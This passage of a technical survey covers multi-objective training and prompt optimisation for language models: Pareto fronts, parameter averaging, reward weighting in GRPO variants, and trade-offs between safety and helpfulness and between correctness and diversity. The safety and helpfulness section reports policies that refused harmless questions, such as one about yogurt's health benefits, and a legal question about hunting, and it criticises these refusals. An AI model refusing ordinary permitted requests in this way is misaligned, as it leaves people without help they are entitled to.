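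The current GEPA library supports named metrics. A developer can report metrics such as accuracy, efficiency and safety for every validation item, then choose what the front tracks. GEPA's *Candidate selection* guide lists four options: one entry per item, one per metric, one per item plus one per metric, or one for every combination of item and metric. By default, the library's main prompt-optimisation function tracks items alone, and its more general function tracks items plus metrics.

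The per-metric option tracks only prompts that match or beat the best score on some entry, so it can leave out part of the ordinary Pareto front. With accuracy and diversity as the only entries, the tracked set in the running example would consist of A, the most accurate prompt, and D, the most diverse. B and C are also on the Pareto front, but GEPA would not keep them as parents because they lead on neither metric, even though they are the compromises a team would want from a front. The options that include items could still keep such prompts, since C may well have the best score on some individual item. The library can also list every prompt it proposed along with its scores, so a team that logs all its metrics can compute the ordinary front afterwards. For shorter prompts, the *Frequently Asked Questions* suggest a metric that penalises length. If that metric subtracts a penalty from accuracy,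 it is a weighted sum again, and the search will tend to miss prompts that lie in a dent in the front.

Adding too many metrics can also make the search less effective. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* guide for AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with language models, recommends three to five at most. With more, nearly every program is best at something, and the search keeps using parents that excel on trivial or noisy metrics. The guide also warns that reporting scores for five benchmarks separately can lead to overfitting on some of them, while their sum carried over better to new benchmarks. GEPA's front over items goes much further by treating every item as a separate metric. This front is a good source of varied parents, but a prompt's place on it is weak evidence of quality, so it helps that GEPA chooses its final prompt by average score.

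*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) used a Pareto front over accuracy, length and safety inside a GEPA-style loop. It was trained on 30 arithmetic problems and tested on 50. With three new prompts per round, the candidates' accuracies were too similar for the front to help much, and test accuracy averaged 39%. With five, it rose to 56%, but this figure comes from only three seeds, which varied widely. Singh's own version of GEPA reached 34%, and the unoptimised prompt that these searches started from scored 62%.

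## Training models for several rewards

Prompt search leaves the model itself unchanged. Training changes its parameters (the network's own weights), and each run takes hours on specialised chips, so a developer can't try hundreds of policies the way MO-CAPO tries hundreds of prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer to a question, a scorer gives the answer a reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. A simple program can check whether an answer is correct or short. For qualities such as helpfulness, the scorer is usually a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. When several metrics matter, each answer gets several rewards. (Diversity is harder to reward, because it belongs to a set of answers and not to any one of them.)

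### Three ways to produce a front

The most direct way to train for several rewards is to fix a weight for each, train on the weighted sum, and repeat the run for other weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, did this with the open-weight model Llama-2-7B, moving the weight on harmlessness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and giving the rest to helpfulness. The eleven runs took 102 GPU hours, about nine each. Because this method trains each policy for its exact weights, researchers use it as the reference for methods that need less compute.

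Training a separate model for each set of reward weights has two weaknesses besides cost. Evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced policies, so a developer may need extra runs to fill the gaps. The runs also cannot reach policies where the Pareto front curves inward, because each run maximises a weighted sum of the rewards.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cut the cost to one run per reward. They start from one pre-trained model and train a copy on each reward separately. Then they average the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. With two rewards, the mixed model has parameters

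$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2,$$

and each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives another policy without further training.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues state what they need as a working hypothesis. For every reward $R_k$,

$$R_k\big(\lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2\big) \;\ge\; \lambda R_k(\theta_1) + (1-\lambda) R_k(\theta_2).$$

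The right-hand side is the average reward from picking one of the two models at random for each question, like the random mixture of prompts A and C. So the hypothesis is that the averaged model does at least as well as the random mixture on every reward. The argument for it is that training from a shared starting point changes the parameters only a little, and the network behaves almost linearly over such small changes. The hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

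In the experiments with LLaMA-7B, the averaged models beat the random mixture. For summarisation, Rame and colleagues also compared their front with one from separate training runs at several reward weightings. Their version of hypervolume is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The averaged models scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for the separate runs, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. They therefore roughly matched the separate runs, with two training runs instead of many. But the test was mild, since the rewards were for completeness and factuality, and Lee and colleagues found that a similar pair hardly conflicts.

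*Rewarded soups* plots test-sample scores across the whole range of $\lambda$, so the points shown were not selected for being favourable. To serve a particular user, the method chooses $\lambda$ on separate validation samples. Choosing the best $\lambda$ from the plot would use the test set as a validation set.

Later methods are designed to make the mixtures more dependable. Bone Soups (2025) trains its models on skewed combinations of the rewards, such as 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.7, and corrects for the skew when it computes the mixing proportions. Lee and colleagues found that it beat Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of rewards they tested, but that the front collapsed at some skews, including 0.6, the value the Bone Soups paper recommends. The released code also tunes some mixing coefficients on validation data that overlaps with the training data, so Lee and colleagues left that step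 out.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) directly addresses the linearity assumption. During training, its method replaces the model with a first-order approximation around the starting parameters, in which the effects of two parameter changes add up. It trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. Training for each preference took about 3.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 2.5 hours for ordinary DPO.

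The linearised version gave smoother fronts than ordinary parameter mixing on a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for helpfulness and verbosity. The difference was clearest when Erdogan scaled the verbosity change up to five times its trained size, where ordinary mixing gave erratic results or lost much of its helpfulness. Erdogan chose the checkpoints (saved model states from training) on a held-out split and plotted the reward front on 100 prompts, which is enough to show a collapse but too few to separate curves that lie close together.

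A third approach trains one model that takes the reward weights as input. In MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, the input begins with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". For each training question, the program draws random weights, writes them into that line, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the rewards. After training, a user can change the trade-off by changing the numbers in the line.

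How well this works depends on which weights the program draws. When Lee and colleagues drew mostly near-equal weights, the model covered the front between harmlessness and helpfulness well, but its front between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Drawing mostly extreme weights recovered the second front. MAESTRO therefore shifts the distribution during training towards the weights on which the current policy performs worst.

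The table compares it with parameter mixing and with two other single-model methods. Rewards-in-Context writes target reward scores into the prompt, and Panacea feeds the weights into added parameters in each layer. The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the last three columns give hypervolume, where higher is better.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
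|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per weight | 11 | 101.9 | plotted only | plotted only | plotted only |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.5 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.1 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.4 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO clearly leads on the first two pairs and ties with Bone Soups on summaries. The reference point depends on the worst scores that any method reached, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matches or exceeds the separate runs on their plots. If every run had converged, a single model could not beat policies optimised for each weight, so this result is presumably due in part to training for only one pass through the data.

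This comparison controls the choice of plotted points better than most comparisons of its kind. All methods used the same eleven preset weights for each pair of rewards, and the hypervolumes are averages over five seeds. Lee and colleagues tuned Panacea's learning rate on items separate from the evaluation items.

A model can also ignore the weights in its input. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that in MO-ODPO, an earlier method of this type, answers generated under different weights had heavily overlapping rewards. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B. The points on its front stayed close together even after further passes through the data, although the original work had reported a well-spread front using a larger model and longer training.

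As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose an extra training term that makes each answer less likely under a different, randomly drawn set of weights. This makes the policies for different weights differ more, but improving them still depends on the usual reward terms.

### Why the stated weights are not the effective ones

All three approaches assume that a weight of 0.7 on a reward means the same thing throughout training. In the most common training method for such rewards it doesn't. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another. If answer $j$ has total reward $r_j$, its advantage is

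$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size determines how strongly.

Suppose a group has four answers, and each gets a reward of 0 or 1 for being correct and another of 0 or 1 for being short. The answers score (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) and (1,1). Their sums are 1, 1, 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are 0, 0, −1.41 and 1.41. The correct long answer and the wrong short one both have an advantage of 0, so the update encourages neither.

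With equal weights, this is technically what the developer asked for, but few developers would want it. A higher weight on correctness breaks the tie. A less visible problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If all four answers to a hard question are wrong, two of them are short, and the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the totals are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. After normalisation, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as if brevity had a weight of 1. Whenever the answers to a question are all wrong or all right, the minor reward alone determines the update, however small its weight.

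Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, focus on the information lost by summing rewards. With two answers per question, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case one answer scores higher on both rewards. GDPO therefore normalises each reward separately within the group, then takes the weighted sum. This makes the gap between the two advantages twice as large in the second case as in the first. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages over the whole batch of questions, which keeps their size stable without changing their order.

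Normalising each reward separately still leaves the first two answers in the four-answer group tied. Correctness becomes 1, −1, −1 and 1, and brevity becomes −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the rewards for each of the first two answers again sum to zero. But separate normalisation does preserve the weights on the hard question, where the short answers get an advantage of 0.1 instead of 1.

It also introduces its own distortion, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies rare events. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and only one, a correct one, is long. That answer scores 1.73 for correctness and −3.87 for length, so with equal weights its advantage is the average of the two, −1.07. The wrong short answers each have an advantage of −0.16, so training suppresses the long correct answer much more strongly than the wrong ones.

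Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, adjust the weights by how much each reward varies within the group. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$, its normalised value gets the weight

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l}.$$

They describe this as strengthening the rewards that carry more signal. However, multiplying a normalised reward by its own standard deviation undoes the normalisation. An identity in the paper's own proofs gives the advantage as

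$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k},$$

which is the GRPO formula for the weighted sum with a different divisor. DVAO always ranks the answers in a group exactly as plain summing does. Its divisor is larger unless the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, so in practice it takes smaller steps on questions where the rewards conflict.

The table gives the advantages for the three groups, with weights that add up to 1. The column for separate normalisation leaves out GDPO's final rescaling.

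| Group and weights | Answer | Summed first | Normalised separately | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different answers, equal weights | correct, long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | wrong, short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | wrong, long | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |
| | correct, short | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| All four wrong, 0.9 on correctness | wrong, short | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| | wrong, long | −1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Sixteen answers, one of them long, equal weights | correct, long | −0.48 | −1.07 | −0.28 |
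| | wrong, short | −0.48 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| | correct, short | 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

None of the three rules makes the stated weights hold in every group. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier than another, training often improves the easier one regardless of the weights, and only a very large difference in weights counteracts this. They recommend changing the reward so that the easier one counts only when the answer passes a threshold on the harder one. If brevity counts only for correct answers, the four answers have totals of 1, 0, 0 and 2 and GRPO advantages of 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 and 1.51, so the correct long answer now scores higher than the wrong short one. Models trained this way did better on the priority reward than models trained only with a larger weight on it, and the remaining weights influenced behaviour more predictably.

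### What the experiments with GDPO and DVAO found

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. When they trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, GDPO reached higher rewards for correctness and format over five runs. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it improved accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, while keeping more answers within the length limit. In the mathematics runs, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps.

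Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison and added their own method. The second reward is for staying within 4,000 tokens in the mathematics tasks and for following the required format in the tool-use tasks. Each cell gives average accuracy and then the share of answers that complied, both in percent, after training with the rewards weighted equally.

| Training | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B | Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B |
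|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 / 90.4 | 33.3 / 94.3 | 36.1 / 5.7 | 47.8 / 0.0 |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 39.9 / 77.8 | 52.6 / 63.5 | 36.6 / 5.6 | 52.3 / 0.0 |
| Summed first | 39.0 / 96.4 | 46.3 / 98.7 | 51.0 / 60.5 | 58.4 / 76.4 |
| Normalised separately | 38.8 / 96.2 | 45.4 / 98.8 | 53.5 / 64.7 | 44.3 / 68.0 |
| GDPO | 13.4 / 97.8 | 14.7 / 100.0 | 52.7 / 65.9 | 60.1 / 68.1 |
| DVAO | 42.2 / 99.9 | 47.5 / 99.9 | 56.7 / 76.7 | 63.0 / 79.2 |

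DVAO beats plain summing on both metrics in all four columns. The two methods rank answers identically, so the benefit must come from the size of the steps. With the 8B model, the run trained on accuracy alone was five points more accurate than DVAO but kept only 63% of its answers within the length limit, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and length on this model. Jiang and colleagues overlook this run when they say that DVAO has the highest average accuracy at every scale.

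GDPO's results in mathematics contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Accuracy fell to less than half the untrained 8B model's. Over 90% of the untrained models' answers were already within the limit, so GDPO magnifies the penalty for the rare long ones. That penalty is unlikely to explain the fall, because separate normalisation without the final rescaling has the same penalty and did almost as well as summing. The rescaling is the only difference between the two formulas, and Liu and colleagues found that it made training more stable. The collapse may therefore come from the implementation or the training settings, and it is weak evidence against GDPO in general.

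To draw a front, Jiang and colleagues trained each method with accuracy weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, using the 4B model for mathematics and the 3B model for tool use. They plot the results but give numerical scores only for equal weights. For DVAO, these are the 42.2 / 99.9 and 56.7 / 76.7 in the table. On the plot, DVAO's front lies above the others, and its compliance stays high at every weight. Plain summing soon stops improving, and the results of the two methods with separate normalisation vary erratically from one weight to the next.

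When all the answers to a question are wrong, as can happen on hard questions, DVAO trains on the length reward alone, even if the accuracy weight is 0.9. This may partly explain the high compliance. It also makes the weight a poor way to choose a trade-off, although the resulting policies may still be good.

Jiang and colleagues trained for a fixed 500 steps, which avoids picking a checkpoint that scored well by chance, and they describe no validation set for choosing checkpoints or weights. However, they compare weights on the same benchmark problems used in the plot, and their tables report a single checkpoint per method. The erratic fronts could therefore be partly variation between runs, and a developer who chose the best of the five weights from the plot would need fresh problems to learn how good that policy is.

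### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The best-known trade-off in this field is between helping with whatever people ask and avoiding harm. Lee and colleagues measured this conflict before any reward training. They sampled answers from the starting model and checked how often two reward models put a pair of answers in the same order, where 50% would be chance. The rate was 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness on both question sets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and 36% to 38% for humour and helpfulness.

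For summary quality and faithfulness, it was 44%, and the Pareto front was small. With another reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and even separate runs for each weight gave only slightly different results. If two rewards are nearly independent, training can raise both, and changing the weights makes little difference.

The 26% applies to two specific reward models, and some of the disagreement comes from their faults. On HH-RLHF, policies trained with a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness model penalised them. When Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models not used in training, the half of each front that favours harmlessness became worse on both metrics. Those policies had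 appeared to give up helpfulness for safety, but under the new scores they were dominated.

An example that Lee and colleagues give from BeaverTails casts doubt on their view that it is a cleaner test because its questions are harmful and refusal is the right response. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the policy with all the weight on helpfulness lists game animals. With equal weights, it adds a reminder about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. Hunting is legal in many places, and the answer with the reminder seems better than the refusal by any ordinary idea of harm.

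The questions used in training may also limit the front. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that most training questions call for either safety or helpfulness, but not both. A plainly harmful request invites a refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, and sampling more answers won't produce one that is both safe and helpful. When they sampled answers to pure safety questions, over 30% got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and the results were similar with 16, 32 or 64 answers per question.

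They then trained Llama 3 on the best and worst answers from these samples. When safety and helpfulness data were mixed, the models were harmless on over 99% of test requests at all three sample sizes, and their helpfulness stayed between 53% and 54.4%, on a scale where the starting model scores 50%. When safety training came after helpfulness training, helpfulness was 39.6%, 34.4% and 46.4% for 16, 32 and 64 samples. It was highest with the most samples, so this second experiment is poor evidence for a fixed ceiling.

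The MORA method rewrites training questions. It finds those on which the model's answers score badly for helpfulness, and uses a language model to merge each one with a question that calls for helpfulness. It then samples answers to several rewritten versions and keeps the version with the largest reward gap between its best acceptable answer and its worst unacceptable one. Those two answers become a training pair for DPO. In the main experiments, 5,856 such examples replaced the pure safety data.

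In a comparison on mixed data, MORA reached 96.5% harmlessness and 79.1% helpfulness. MO-ODPO, the weight-conditioned method, came closest on harmlessness at 95.0%, but reached only 69.1% helpfulness. The most helpful of the other methods reached 75.0% helpfulness but only 69.4% harmlessness. MORA's policy dominates all the others, so their scores were not the limit of what the model could do.

This is good evidence that a Pareto front depends on the training data, but it doesn't establish that the questions cause the conflict. MORA changes both the questions and the choice of answer pairs, so either could explain the gain. The runs closest to a control, which trained on 16 to 64 answers per original question, used a different helpfulness dataset. Each method is also represented by only one policy, so the results don't show how the trade-off would look at other reward weights.

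Huang and colleagues also reduce a different conflict from the one that Lee and colleagues measure. Lee and colleagues score the same answer for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Huang and colleagues measure harmlessness on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. A model could score perfectly on both by refusing everything in the first set and answering everything in the second. The loss of helpfulness after safety training therefore means that the model became less useful on ordinary requests, which better training questions can plausibly prevent. Better questions can't remove the conflict within a single answer, because a refusal to explain bomb-making is unhelpful to the person who asked.

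Some methods handle conflicts in the data by deleting the examples on which the two qualities disagree. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, argue against filtering out every such pair. Their method chooses which labels to collect when labelling is expensive, and it can request helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately. It favours labels predicted to contradict the policy's current preference, because those change the policy most. Pairs on which the two qualities disagree remain eligible for labelling.

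With 1,800 labels on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the method raised the lower of the two average rewards above that of random selection for all three models tested. The gain was large for Llama-3.2-3B, from 3.79 to 7.66, and small for Gemma-3-4B, from 8.54 to 9.13. Vu and colleagues also found that indiscriminately removing the conflicting pairs can make the trained policy worse. Their error bars come from three evaluation seeds, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

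## Correctness against diversity

Diversity is a property of a set of answers, so its measured value depends on how many answers a team samples and which ones it counts as the same. These choices partly determine how strongly diversity appears to conflict with correctness.

### Measuring a set of answers

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. With $k = 1$ it is ordinary mean correctness. If a policy solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent try, then over $N$ problems

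$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

Suppose policy P solves each problem with probability 0.6 per try, while policy Q always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the others.

| Policy | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.600 | 0.840 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Q | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Q is better on pass@1 and P on pass@8, so neither dominates the other. Q suits a user who reads one answer, while P suits a team that can check eight attempts and keep a correct one, for example by running tests on code.

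The conflict is milder if the team can combine answers from both policies. With six answers from Q and two from P, mean correctness is 0.675 and pass@8 is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.952. Compared with using Q alone, correctness falls by 2.5 percentage points and pass@8 rises by 25. If the team instead picked one policy at random for all eight answers, choosing Q with probability 0.75, pass@8 would be only 0.775.

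In practice nobody knows $p_i$. Putting the observed share of correct answers into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator takes $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, and computes the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers out of 16, this estimator gives a pass@8 of 0.767, while the simple formula gives 0.656. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws 256 answers per problem to estimate pass@k up to $k = 128$. It uses pass@k as its measure of diversity in mathematics, because a policy that tries more approaches is more likely to find one that works.

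Pass@k doesn't directly measure variety, though. P's answers vary between right and wrong, but its right answers could all be identical. A policy that gives the same correct proof every time scores 1.0 at every $k$.

A more direct way to measure diversity is to count distinct answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and define an answer's diversity as the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three and scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1.

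Counts like these depend on the number of samples. If a policy picks uniformly among five answers, two draws contain 1.8 distinct answers on average, or 90% of the number of draws. Ten draws contain about 4.5 distinct answers, or 45%. The policy is the same in both cases, so diversity scores are comparable only at the same sample size.

They also depend on who judges whether two answers are the same. In one example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets. Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" four times. After training for diversity, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with different reasons for Bellroy each time. The researchers consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct, but someone looking for a shop would count three different answers. The trained model also explained its choices at length, although the user had asked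 it to leave out the reasoning.

Similarity-based scores avoid a yes-or-no judgement about whether two answers are different. The Vendi score is calculated from a table of pairwise similarities between $n$ answers. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of this table divided by $n$, the score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$, an effective number of different answers. Two unrelated answers score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with similarity 0.5 score about 1.75.

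All of these measures can score nonsense highly, because nonsense is often very varied. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns against interpreting raw diversity on its own when many outputs are poor. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, count only answers whose quality exceeds 95% of the average quality from ordinary sampling on the same prompt. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, divide possible answers into cells by features such as code length and programming style, and keep the best answer in each cell. They report the share of cells filled and the total quality of the answers kept.

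Filtered scores of this kind measure only the answers that remain after the bad ones are removed. A policy can score well even if most of its answers are bad, as long as the good ones are varied. A team whose users see unfiltered answers needs mean correctness as a separate metric.

### Why training narrows the range of answers

When training rewards only correctness, a policy that always gives the same correct solution gets the same reward as one that alternates among ten correct solutions. The reward alone therefore neither prevents nor explains a loss of diversity.

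Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse an idealised version of training. The policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If the reward $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

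where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They identify two biases. Under "selection bias", training is more likely to reward solutions that were already common, because it can only reward answers it has sampled. Under "reinforcement bias", a common solution gains more probability than a rare one.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, which the starting policy produces with probabilities 0.30 and 0.02. In eight samples, the common one has a 94% chance of appearing at least once and the rare one has a 15% chance. If training samples only the common one and multiplies its weight by 4, the rare one's probability falls from 0.020 to 0.011.

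If training finds both the common and the rare solution, it multiplies the probability of each by 4. The common solution gains much more in absolute terms, but the rare one still makes up 6% of the correct answers. In this model, therefore, reinforcement bias can't reduce the variety of correct answers by itself, and the narrowing comes from selection. Repeated updates worsen the narrowing, because a solution that training missed once is even less likely to appear in the next batch.

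The effect is most extreme in training without reference answers. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared TTRL, which treats the model's most frequent answer to each problem as correct, with their own method, EVOL-RL, which also rewards novel reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 problems of the AIME mathematics competition and tested it on those and the 2025 problems.

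| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 42.0 |

After TTRL, pass@1 and pass@16 are equal on the 2024 problems. The model solves five of the thirty problems every time and never solves the others, so it has become policy Q. It is better than the untrained model on pass@1 and much worse on pass@16. EVOL-RL scores higher than either model on both metrics, so the task doesn't force a choice between those two.

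On problems with known answers, the loss of diversity takes more samples to appear. Gai and colleagues compared models trained by GRPO, the group-based method from the last section, with their base model. The GRPO models were 9.5 points ahead at $k = 1$ and still 5.1 ahead at $k = 1{,}024$, but 3.8 behind at $k = 8{,}192$. Evidently, there were a few problems that the base model could solve once in several thousand tries and the trained models had almost stopped solving. Few users can draw 8,192 answers, so for most purposes GRPO's gain in accuracy outweighed its loss of diversity.

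Other stages of development also make answers less varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of diversity from training on example answers to the model neglecting rare patterns in the small set of examples and forgetting some of what it learned before. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the role markers that structure a chat make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperature.

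*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity in models trained on human preferences to raters' tendency to favour familiar text. By the formula above, if the reward includes a bonus $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$ for answers the starting model finds likely, the optimum contains $\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. An exponent above 1 shifts probability from rare answers to common ones, even when all of them are equally good.

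### What temperature and entropy bonuses cost

The easiest way to restore variety is to raise the temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a higher $T$ makes unlikely words more likely, whether they are good or bad. The chance of making at least one error also grows with the length of the answer. If each word has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-word answer has a 90% chance of being right. Raising the chance of error to 0.5% per word lowers that to 61%.

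Lamont, Walder and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch for Pass@k?*, measured the effect of temperature on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that starts from a fully masked answer and fills in words anywhere in it over several steps. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, pass@16 rose from 19.5% at temperature 0, where all sixteen answers are identical, to 42.7% at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it fell to 7.7%, because most of the programs no longer worked. Raising the temperature therefore trades correctness for coverage only up to a point, beyond which both get worse.

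Geng and colleagues found the same in open-ended writing with GPT-OSS-120B. They measured the Vendi score of the good enough answers among 128 samples. For stories, the score was 5.25 at temperature 1. At temperature 3, it fell to 3.07 when the model could choose among the ten most likely words at each step, and to 0.44 when it could choose among twenty. The Vendi score of a non-empty set is at least 1, so a score of 0.44 presumably means that most prompts had no acceptable story left.

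An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability more evenly, has a similar effect during training. In the version that Gai and colleagues analyse, the reward becomes $r(y) - \gamma \ln \pi_0(y)$, which gives more reward to answers that were unlikely under the starting policy. The optimum then contains $\pi_0(y)^{1-\gamma/\beta}$, and an exponent below 1 flattens the distribution over all answers, including the wrong ones.

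To see the drawback, suppose the example has 68 different wrong answers, each with probability 0.01. The table sets $\gamma/\beta$ to 0.5 and keeps the factor of 4 for correct answers. The last row shows the method of Gai and colleagues, which flattens only the correct answers.

| Policy | Common solution | Rare solution | pass@1 | Chance that two correct answers are the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
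| Before training | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.320 | 0.88 |
| Only the common solution rewarded | 0.632 | 0.011 | 0.642 | 0.97 |
| Both solutions rewarded | 0.612 | 0.041 | 0.653 | 0.88 |
| Both rewarded, entropy bonus | 0.229 | 0.059 | 0.288 | 0.67 |
| Both rewarded, only correct answers flattened | 0.638 | 0.165 | 0.802 | 0.67 |

The entropy bonus makes the correct answers more varied but leaves the policy less accurate than before training, because it rewards rare answers, many of which are wrong.

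How much this matters depends on how many correct solutions there are. Gai and colleagues counted them on four kinds of problem and measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 (arithmetic puzzles) | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

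Pass@8 should benefit from variety, yet it fell on the two tasks with few solutions. Four tasks are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern explains why some researchers recommend adding entropy and others removing it.

### Rewarding variety among correct answers

Nothing in these results makes the conflict inherent, since the errors come from encouraging variety everywhere. Zhou and colleagues prove that a different objective avoids the conflict, at least in an idealised setting. They add to expected correctness a term $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d(y,y')]$, the average difference between two answers drawn from the policy, and assume that the correct solutions form several groups that differ more from each other than within themselves. If $D$ is the largest possible difference and

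$$0 < \lambda < \frac{1}{2D},$$

every optimal policy is always correct and uses every group.

Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from a wrong answer to a correct one gains $\varepsilon$ in correctness and loses at most $2\lambda D\varepsilon$ in variety. When $\lambda$ is below the bound, the gain is always larger, so variety affects only the choice among correct answers. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of which answers are correct and a policy that can take any form, so the two goals are compatible in principle, but a real model may not be able to reach both.

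EVOL-RL applies the same priority without knowing the answers. Responses that agree with the majority get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and those that disagree get one between −1 and −0.5. Novelty changes the reward only within each range. The method also adds an entropy bonus and loosens the limits on how much one update can raise the probability of a rare response. When Zhou and colleagues removed the novelty reward from the run in the table, pass@16 on the 2024 problems fell from 40.9 to 35.6, still above TTRL's 16.7. Most of the gain over TTRL therefore came from the other two changes. Novelty mattered more in a run trained on a different problem set, MATH-500, where removing it cut the same score from 43.2 to 27.0.

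Gai and colleagues call their method differential smoothing. Its basic version gives the bonus for rarity only to correct answers:

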